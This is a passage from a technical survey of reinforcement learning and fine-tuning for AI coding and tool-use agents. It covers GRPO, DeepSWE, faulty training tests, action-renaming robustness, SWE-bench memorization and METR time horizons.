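where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts pass, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.6, so rare successes count for more.

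The trainer also limits how far one update can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With an upper limit of 1.2, the update gains nothing from raising a successful token's probability by more than a fifth. A token with a 1% chance can then rise only to about 1.2%, so unusual but useful actions spread slowly.

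Loosening the upper limit can help a lot. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained small models to solve mathematics, science and programming problems with a code interpreter. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 68.1% on AIME 2025 when trained with a looser limit and a penalty for overlong answers, but peaked at 40.9% with a stricter version of GRPO. The looser version passed 40.9% within 100 steps.

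### The model has to succeed sometimes

A group teaches nothing unless its results differ. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts give mixed results is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with mixed results | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
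| 90% | 57% | 14 |

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts needs about ten times as many runs per useful group as one that succeeds on 20%. A few demonstrations that raise a model's success rate from 1% to 20% could therefore save far more work than they take to produce.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the share of useful groups is usually lower than an average success rate suggests. The ASAP tests of base models ran each task eight times, which makes one group per task. Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeded in 7.4% of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, the formula would predict mixed results on 46% of them, but the model had mixed results on 24%. The stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had mixed results on 43%.

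Yu and colleagues trained two models on the same 30,000 problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved steadily, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was too weak for the tasks, and its average reward stayed near zero. The 7B model began to learn properly after they removed the problems it always or never solved in eight attempts and adjusted the mix of difficulty to suit it.

### Two coding agents trained without a teacher

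Together AI and the Agentica group trained the coding agent DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already post-trained, without using demonstrations (Together AI, *DeepSWE*, 2025). In 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. This is slightly higher than the 40.2% that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached after training on 5,016 Claude trajectories, although the starting models differ.

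Each step used 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, so the run included about 102,000 attempts. None of the 4,500 training tasks came from projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified. Training took six days on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours.

The agent also learned when to think. Its reasoning per step became shorter on average, while its runs became longer. It used about 2,000 tokens to find a bug's cause or plan a fix, but only 100 to 200 to scroll through a file. It learned this pattern without demonstrations, so some of the overthinking in reasoning models may go away with practice on agent tasks.

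In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from a weaker agent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. It would describe an edit without issuing a command the scaffold could read, or issue several commands at once.

The researchers ran this model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks, with a worked example in the prompt, and collected 6,548 successful runs. They trained the model on these once, masking the turns that caused formatting errors. They then ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, with ten attempts per task, on 16 machines with eight H200 processors each. In the later rounds, they dropped the easiest tasks and those the model never solved, and doubled the limits on turns and context length.

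| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | New tasks from May 2025, pass@1 | New tasks from June 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After training on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

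Training the model on its own successes nearly doubled its score, probably in large part by fixing the format. The first stage of reinforcement learning added another 15 points. The second stage did little on the new tasks, and its 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to the longer context in that test. Memorized fixes are unlikely to explain the overall improvement, because the gains on new tasks were large.

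Similar runs don't always work this well. SkyRL-Agent, which Golubev and colleagues include in their comparison, improved Qwen3-14B only from 18.0% to 21.6%. Small technical choices can also ruin a run. Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates attempts partway through training, and the new version discarded unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, because the training formula assumes that attempts are sampled from all the tokens the model could choose.

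The two teams disagree about whether to train on attempts that run out of time, steps or context. Together AI excluded them from the loss, because an agent may find a fix by chance and then keep changing files at random, and rewarding that behavior can make training collapse. Golubev and colleagues warn that the agent is stuck in a loop in many of these attempts, and that an agent never penalized for looping may do it more. Both could be right, because Together AI's argument concerns overlong attempts that pass and the warning about loops concerns those that fail. A trainer could therefore exclude only the overlong attempts that pass.

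### Do demonstrations help reinforcement learning?

Together AI also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had been trained to imitate Claude's trajectories. None improved in 100 rounds. Imitation may have made the models' attempts too similar, and similar attempts are more likely to all pass or all fail. In the HotpotQA experiment by Zhai and colleagues, imitation sharply reduced the number of different search sequences a model tried.

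Yu and colleagues got the opposite result, as long as the demonstrations were real. An easy way to make tool-use demonstrations is to take a finished chain of thought and replace some of its steps with tool calls and their results. These stitched trajectories show how to call a tool, but not a real decision to call one or what to do when a call fails. Yu and colleagues compared a public dataset of stitched trajectories against 3,000 real ones, which a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, produced by using the tool.

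| Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without a tool, before training | 47.4% |
| With a tool, before training | 16.3% |
| With a tool, after stitched trajectories | 3.7% |
| With a tool, after real trajectories | 29.8% |
| With a tool, after real trajectories and reinforcement learning | 70.0% |

The stitched trajectories made the model a worse agent than it had been with no training. Real trajectories also gave reinforcement learning successful attempts to learn from on far more problems. After training on them, the model solved 72.9% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 22.2% after training on stitched ones. The reinforcement learning ran on eight A100 processors.

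The model learned less mathematics than the rise from 29.8% to 70.0% suggests, because it could already score 47.4% without a tool. Part of the gain came from learning not to be hindered by the interface. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the finished agent scored 26.8%, while the original model scored 35.1% without tools.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with long reasoning training, almost stopped calling the tool when Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to it directly. It could often get the reward by reasoning alone, so training did little to reinforce tool use. After imitating the real trajectories, it did use the tool, but it finished no better than the model without long reasoning training.

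This is discouraging for the idea that strong reasoning models learn agent tasks quickly, but tool use was optional here. On coding tasks, which require tools, Together AI got its large gain with Qwen3-32B's long reasoning switched on and only a limited gain with reasoning switched off.

### Practicing specific weaknesses

A reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which step went wrong. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tried to use fewer attempts by training on one weakness at a time. One language model compares the agent's successful and failed runs and identifies recurring weaknesses, such as stopping before every part of a task is done. Another writes a practice environment for each weakness, in which success depends mainly on the weak skill. GRPO then trains a separate LoRA adapter, about 5% the size of the model, in each environment. Finally, small added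 layers learn to choose an adapter for each token.

Three adapters raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 41.0%, and a single adapter raised it to 36.6%. Training took up to 40 rounds per adapter on four to eight A100 processors. Kang and colleagues identified the agent's weaknesses on separate SWE-smith tasks, so the agent didn't train on the benchmark.

On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the same model improved from 32.9% to 48.2% after 5,120 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on the benchmark's own environment leveled off at 37.8%. No stronger agent provided trajectories to copy, but the models that diagnosed the weaknesses and wrote the environments supplied outside knowledge about what to practice.

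The gains were smaller for a stronger model. Qwen3.6-27B rose from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench.

### How wrong tests waste a run

Current runs can be small. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. This required 10,240 attempts, a tenth of what the DeepSWE agent needed, and took 168 to 401 GPU-hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

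They mainly studied the tests that decide the reward. They audited the tasks in SWE-Gym with two families of language models, Claude and GPT, and counted a suspected fault only if a test rejected an alternative fix that followed the bug report. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that could reject a correct fix. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of a sample of 45 suspected faults, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

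One pandas task is to discourage a certain kind of input, but the report gives no wording for the warning. The hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. Training on that group rewards guessing or remembering the sentence.

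The faults hurt training in two ways. Among the 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a faulty test. These tasks used up attempts and produced almost no learning. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did more direct damage, because they made up about a fifth of the groups with mixed results. The faults may also explain why Together AI got little from SWE-Gym, where too many groups failed completely.

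Zhang and colleagues compared training on the original tasks, on the originals without the ones the model never solved, and on audited tasks as difficult as the originals. They ran each version three times and tested it on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
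| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Auditing increased the average gain across the two benchmarks from 1.4 points to 3.9. All three audited runs gained more than all three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Longer training on the original tasks also seemed to hurt performance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the original runs peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited runs ended at 53.0%.

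At least a quarter of the passing patches in the audited set were wrong. Adding tests that caught some of these patches made no detectable difference to the final scores.

| Starting model | Size of the run | SWE-bench Verified before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (Golubev and colleagues) | More than 100 rounds, over 100,000 attempts | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (DeepSWE agent) | 200 steps, about 102,000 attempts | 23% | 42.2% |
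| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (TRACE) | Three adapters, up to 40 rounds each | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (audited SWE-Gym) | 80 steps, 10,240 attempts | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (TRACE) | Adapters as above | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The models that started as weak agents gained 15 to 28 points, while those that were already good gained about 5. The 10,240-attempt run therefore shows what a small budget can add to a finished agent, but it isn't evidence that the same budget would turn a model without agent training into an agent.

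### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

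Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that imitating a stronger teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

Two studies support this view, though less strongly than they first appear to. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got right only after a short training run, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But the original model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were never far beyond its ability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems,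 as these percentages suggest, the drop in pass@64 is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

All of these tasks are ones the model answers in a single turn. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that interaction with an environment might get past the limit, and most of the later agent studies point that way:

- Golubev and colleagues' agent improved its pass@10 by 15 points during reinforcement learning, after its formatting had already improved.
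- *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for knowledge, reports that the trained agent did better with two attempts than its starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, did with sixteen.
- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found trained agents ahead of their starting models at every number of attempts it increased to, with three training algorithms and several models.
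- Yu and colleagues saw both average scores and pass@32 rise by more than 10 points with the looser limit on updates. With the strict version, they saw the usual trade-off.

When a model gets only ten or sixteen attempts at each task, though, better reliability can look like a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 2% to 20%, its chance of solving the task within ten attempts rises from 18% to 89%.

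Zhai and colleagues used 64 attempts, but their result rests on a handful of questions. Reinforcement learning also slightly lowered their agent's pass@1 on the questions that needed dependent searches, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The training may have expanded what the agent could do, but it did not make the agent more likely to succeed in a single attempt on these questions.

What the model learned earlier may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to a partly pretrained model. When the model had already trained on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Without that step, it raised both. A model that has never trained on examples of agents at work might also gain more from reinforcement learning, though nobody has run this experiment on agent tasks. *RL Grokking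 Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages enabled a model to solve a whole family of programming puzzles, which suggests that the order of training matters too.

For agents, the two sides may be describing the same change at different scales. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It would finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it would finish about once in 13. The model could already do every step, but in a test with 64 attempts the improvement would almost certainly look like a new ability. A model's pass@64 before training is therefore not a safe upper limit on what it could do as an agent after a short run.

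## Does the gained skill carry over to new tools and longer tasks?

Most agent-tuning studies test a model on the kind of task it trained on, often in the same scaffold. LIMI's 28-point gain shrank to 3.4 points when its developers ran outside tests. A high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show whether an agent has learned what its tools do or which strings of text tend to appear in successful runs.

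### When only the action names change

In February 2026, Gu and colleagues published a test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). It uses 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, including online shopping, household chores, database queries and word games. In each environment, PIPE changes the words an agent must write to act, but keeps the tasks, the tools and the descriptions of what each tool does the same.

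PIPE renames actions in two ways. One version uses synonyms, so in the WebShop shopping environment `search` might become `find` and `click` might become `press`. The other uses meaningless labels such as `z1` and `z2`, so the agent has to rely on the descriptions. A small program translates the new names back for the environment and rejects the old ones with an error message.

An agent that understands its tools should adjust almost immediately when they change. In one of the paper's examples, a fine-tuned agent wrote `click[delft]`, and the environment returned a message that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press`. The agent then wrote `click[xx-large]`, repeating the invalid command.

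The first models Gu and colleagues tested were the AgentLM models, which AgentTuning produced from Llama 2 in 2023, and Agent-FLAN. These are their scores on WebShop:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
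| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

All three AgentLM models beat GPT-3.5 with the original names but can hardly shop with synonyms. The synonyms are a fairer test than the meaningless labels, because GPT-5-mini also fails with those.

WebShop is the most extreme case. AgentLM-14B's score fell from 14.6 to about 7 on operating-system tasks. Its score didn't fall on database tasks, although the 70B model's score on those tasks dropped from 42 to 2 with synonyms.

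### What newer models kept

Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned four newer models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Google's Gemma 3 family, on about 14,000 trajectories from the ten AgentGym environments. Qwen3-14B was the strongest of the four. In its results below, the "new names" columns average the two kinds of renaming.

| Environment | Original names: before training | After | New names: before training | After |
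|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6 | 88.9 | 9.6 | 82.9 |
| SciWorld (simulated science experiments) | 54.6 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| Maze | 100 | 32 | 100 | 22 |
| Wordle | 100 | 32 | 98 | 26 |

On WebShop, the model kept more than 90% of its gain after the renaming, so it had clearly learned something about shopping. On SciWorld, it kept only about a third. On the household chores, training slightly improved performance with the old names but worsened it with the new ones.

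WebShop dominates any average of these results. Six of the ten environments, including WebShop, have at least 90 test tasks. Across the other five, training raised Qwen3-14B's average by 7 points with the original names but not at all with the new names. It raised Qwen3-8B's average by 12.7 points with the original names and 4.9 points with the new names.

One reason, seen in the agents' SciWorld logs, is that the fine-tuned models repeatedly tried an obsolete action name. Qwen3-14B did so four or five times per task, and Gemma3-4B did so 13 or 14 times. Before training, Qwen3-14B had almost never done this, and Gemma3-4B only rarely.

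Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. If it uses the old names $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ times and the new names $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its interface reliance over $K$ tasks is

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

A value of 3 means the agent uses the old name about three times as often as the new one. In SciWorld, training raised Qwen3-14B from 0.8 to 3.9. On AgentBench's household tasks, AgentLM-14B (which the paper also calls 13B) scored 15.5.

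Interface reliance doesn't fully explain the results, however. It is close to 1 for the AgentLM models on WebShop, where they collapsed, which could mean either that they followed whichever name came first in the prompt or that they made hardly any valid calls. The collapse may come more from older models failing when any part of a familiar prompt changes than from their having learned the specific word `click`.

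### A strong model that got worse

The Maze and Wordle results are worrying for a different reason. The models got worse at both tasks even though the training data included 215 maze trajectories and 955 Wordle trajectories. With the original action names, Qwen3-14B solved all 25 mazes before training and only 8 afterwards, and its Wordle scores were the same. Qwen3-8B fell from 80% to 16% on Maze and from 88% to 20% on Wordle. The test sets are small, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

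The paper doesn't explain the drop. Both games reward careful reasoning before each move, and imitating trajectories with brief thoughts may have taught the model to move without working the problem out. If so, ordinary demonstrations would harm strong reasoning models most. Gemma3-4B could barely play either game before fine-tuning. Its average over the ten environments rose from 27.5 to 42.8, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 64.8 to 61.6 because its scores dropped on the small test sets.

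Fine-tuning on 14,000 poorly chosen trajectories can make a strong model worse at tasks it could do without any agent training, so a strong prior doesn't guarantee that the training will be sample-efficient. A developer could probably avoid this loss by using better demonstrations or leaving out tasks that the model already solves.

### Does better data reduce the problem?

Gu and colleagues think it does, and offer Agent-FLAN as one piece of evidence. Agent-FLAN was trained on conversational rather than rigidly formatted trajectories, and its scores fell less than those of the AgentLM models in most environments. They call this a correlation, but it is a weak one, because Agent-FLAN solved none of the household tasks with the original names and scored only 2.5 on knowledge-graph questions, so those scores had little room to fall. Its good score on WebShop collapsed too.

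Agents coped better with renamed actions when the training data covered few tools with many trajectories. SQLGym has one action and 3,000 training trajectories, and renaming that action changed the fine-tuned models' scores by less than 2 points. SciWorld has 26 actions and 2,120 trajectories, and all four fine-tuned models lost between 21 and 31 points when its actions were renamed.

The amount of practice per tool may well be what matters. The AgentLM models collapsed most on AgentBench's version of WebShop, which looks like a counterexample because it has only two actions, but they were trained on just 351 WebShop trajectories. The Qwen models were trained on 3,930 from AgentGym and lost only 4 to 6 points. The models in the two experiments are also two generations apart, which could also explain the difference.

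Longer training sometimes helps an agent cope with renamed actions. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentTuning's data for eight passes and tested it after each one. On database tasks, the early passes raised the score with the old action names and lowered it with the new ones, but later passes closed much of the gap. On SciWorld, the gap persisted throughout. A developer who stops training when the ordinary benchmark score looks best may therefore end up with a brittle agent. None of these experiments tested the obvious remedy of varying the action names between training trajectories.

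Anyone who controls the scaffold can also easily work around a model's brittleness to tool names. PIPE's translator could run in reverse, presenting unfamiliar tools under the names the model knows. This only works when the new tool does the same job as an old one.

### New scaffolds and new programming languages

Moving an agent from one coding scaffold to another is a more realistic test than renaming every action, because developers do it in practice. Ahmad and colleagues trained models on trajectories from either OpenHands or SWE-agent, then tested them in both. Using the unfamiliar scaffold lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1 to 5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

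These losses are small, but the two scaffolds are similar and each model was trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations. The WorkForge office agents, trained on 8,000 runs each, did much worse outside the scaffold that produced their training data.

Skills transfer less completely between programming languages. Ahmad and colleagues' starting model solved 33.5% of SWE-bench Multilingual. Training on only the Python trajectories raised that to 43.1%, and training on all nine languages raised it to 57.1%. When the agent wrote out its reasoning, the Python-only version scored 33.2%, no better than the starting model. Python makes up less than a quarter of the dataset, so part of the difference comes from the amount of data.

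One result suggests that an agent can score well on SWE-bench Verified and still fail most tasks on another benchmark. In Ahmad and colleagues' evaluation, the rival agent trained on 71,000 Python trajectories scored 59.2% on Verified and 45.2% on Multilingual, but it failed on most SWE-bench Pro tasks, and they could not obtain a meaningful score. They don't give the cause. The agent may have been incompatible with the scaffold rather than unable to fix the bugs, but that would still make it of little use in that scaffold.

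### How much of a SWE-bench score is memory?

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from popular public projects, so a model may recognize the code it is supposed to explore. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug report, renamed files, classes and functions, and shuffled definitions within files. They also rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior, so the bug remained. Reviewers checked a sample of the disguised tasks.

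Four commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. The renaming lowered scores the most. The agents also took extra steps, over 80% of them to navigate the code.

The disguise might make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to bug reports that appeared after the models' release. Scores on those reports held steady, although the agents still needed more steps. This is good evidence that scores drop on SWE-bench Verified because the disguise removes details the models recognize.

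They also asked the models about each bug without showing them any code, revealing the bug report a little at a time. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where the model named the right file or function, which a good programmer could sometimes guess from a partial report. The stronger evidence is that the models recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of tasks.

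Memorization therefore inflates the scores, but most of each score remains after the disguise. Memorization probably explains even less of the *gain* from agent fine-tuning. Golubev and colleagues' agent also improved greatly on new bug reports, and the model trained on pre-1931 text learned to fix a few bugs even though its pretraining included none of these projects.

Faulty tests are the other main reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so an agent that fixed every bug correctly might still fail up to 16% of the benchmark. This hardly affects an agent scoring 40%, but it limits the scores of the strongest agents, which makes the gap between a fine-tuned small model and a frontier model look smaller than it is.

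### Harder tests

SWE-bench Pro has harder issues, so it should show whether fine-tuning only taught an agent to fix easy bugs. The table shows the best agent from Ahmad and colleagues alongside the comparison scores they collected. Qwen3.5-122B was one of the agent's two teachers.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 50.0% | 33.5% | 28.4% |
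| The same model after 207,489 trajectories | 61.7% | 57.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72.0% | 68.3% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 55.6% |

On this evidence, the skill carries over to harder bugs. Fine-tuning added 8 points on Pro, nearly as much as it added on Verified. The fine-tuned model scores 61.7% on Verified and only 36.8% on Pro, but GPT-5.2 falls by almost as much, from 80.0% to 55.6%, so the drop alone doesn't show a failure to generalize.

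The comparison with Qwen3.5-122B is less favorable. The student trails it by 10 points on Verified and by 17 on Pro, so it may have picked up its teacher's way of handling routine bugs more fully than its way of handling hard ones. (The other teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, leads by about 19 points on both, so this isn't a firm pattern.)

This agent was also trained on over 200,000 demonstrations, starting from a model that Alibaba had already trained for agentic coding, so it isn't an example of light tuning. There are few results on hard benchmarks for agents trained on small datasets. The short reinforcement-learning run on 512 audited tasks added less than half as many points on Pro as on Verified, and the WorkForge agent was still far behind the best commercial model on Agents' Last Exam after training on 16,000 trajectories.

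Terminal-Bench and the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark would be even better tests, because their tasks look less like the bug reports in the training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* uses the DeepSWE benchmark, but with a training mixture of about 430,000 trajectories. Results from an agent trained on 500 or 5,000 trajectories would be more informative.

The commercial models in the table date from late 2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since then. The clearest measure of that improvement is how long a task an agent can finish.

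### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes humans two hours.

To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first work out how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time, $H$ the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

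$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

The predicted success rate is always one half when the task length $t$ equals the agent's horizon $H$. With $\beta = 1$, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and under 4% of 27-hour tasks.

The leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

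Individual estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the older task suite had become too easy to distinguish the best models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of that suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

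The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

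SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of short tasks. An agent that solved every task under an hour and none of the longer ones would score 91%. If Fithian's curve also holds for bug reports, many of these tasks fall on its flat stretch, where a modest improvement in skill lets an agent handle much longer tasks. Extrapolating from agent-tuning gains on this benchmark would then overestimate performance on day-long projects.

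### How long a task can a lightly tuned agent finish?

No one appears to have published a time horizon for a cheaply fine-tuned open-weight model. METR focuses on public frontier models and skips some of those because its staff time is limited.

A comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough guess of Kimi-Dev's time horizon. After training on 5,016 demonstrations, Kimi-Dev matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading model in late 2024, when the longest horizons were still under an hour. If the two models also performed similarly on other software tasks, Kimi-Dev's horizon would be under an hour too, and those of today's best public models would be at least 27 times as long. I expect the true gap to be wider, because Claude was a general model and Kimi-Dev was trained heavily on the skill the benchmark tests.

 

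The starting model matters here too. Kimi-Dev started from a 2024 model, and a newer open-weight model would probably perform better after training on the same demonstrations.

Long tasks also reveal weaknesses that are easy to miss on short ones. When Ahmad and colleagues ran their agent on SWE-bench Multilingual in OpenHands, it got stuck in a loop in 5–10% of cases and used up all 250 turns. An agent that gets stuck on one bug in fifteen can still score well on a benchmark, but on a project with fifteen such bugs in a row, it would avoid getting stuck only about a third of the time.

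### What "competent" covers so far

Small amounts of agent training have produced models that fix roughly 20% to 60% of clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, using familiar tools. Most of these bugs would take a developer less than an hour to fix. A patch can also pass the tests without doing the job well. The short news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the patches that pass SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions.

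Even the best models do worse on work that no program can grade. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bug fixes is unlikely to teach a model the judgment that frontier models still lack after far more training.

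In the missing experiment, researchers would take one strong reasoning model with little agent training, fine-tune copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories, and test each copy on tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a full day. If SWE-bench scores kept rising with more trajectories but the length of task the copies could complete stopped growing at an hour, light tuning would be improving the model's bug fixing but not its ability to work autonomously on longer tasks.

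## Why do developers of open-weight agents train on so much more?

A few thousand demonstrations can turn a good model into a useful bug fixer, but the companies behind the leading open-weight agents train on far more. GLM-5, the 2026 successor to GLM-4.5, was mid-trained on about 1.55 trillion tokens, according to the review of earlier recipes in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was mid-trained on trillions of tokens. By comparison, LIMI's 78 trajectories contain 3.3 million tokens.

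These totals exaggerate the contrast, because most of the tokens aren't demonstrations. GLM-5's mid-training included 160 billion tokens of software-engineering data, built from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training included 600 billion tokens of code repositories in 370 programming languages. Release reports rarely include measurements of what each ingredient contributes, so in October 2026 a team at NVIDIA published its own recipe with those measurements.

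### NVIDIA's mid-training experiment

The team started from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a base model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Its pretraining used sequences of 8,000 tokens and included almost no agent interactions. The team applied agent fine-tuning directly to one copy. They first mid-trained two others on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 256,000 tokens, long enough for many whole repositories and long agent runs.

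In the full mixture, about 41% of the tokens were pull requests with their surrounding code, and 20% were whole repositories. Edit histories and build logs made up 4%, and other long documents 5%. Another 20% was repeated pretraining data, included to limit forgetting. The last 10% was agent trajectories from more than ten scaffolds. The team left these trajectories out for one of the two mid-trained copies.

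The team then fine-tuned all three copies identically on about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2. They ran a shorter version with 33 billion tokens and a full version with 100 billion, close to the point where more fine-tuning stopped helping.

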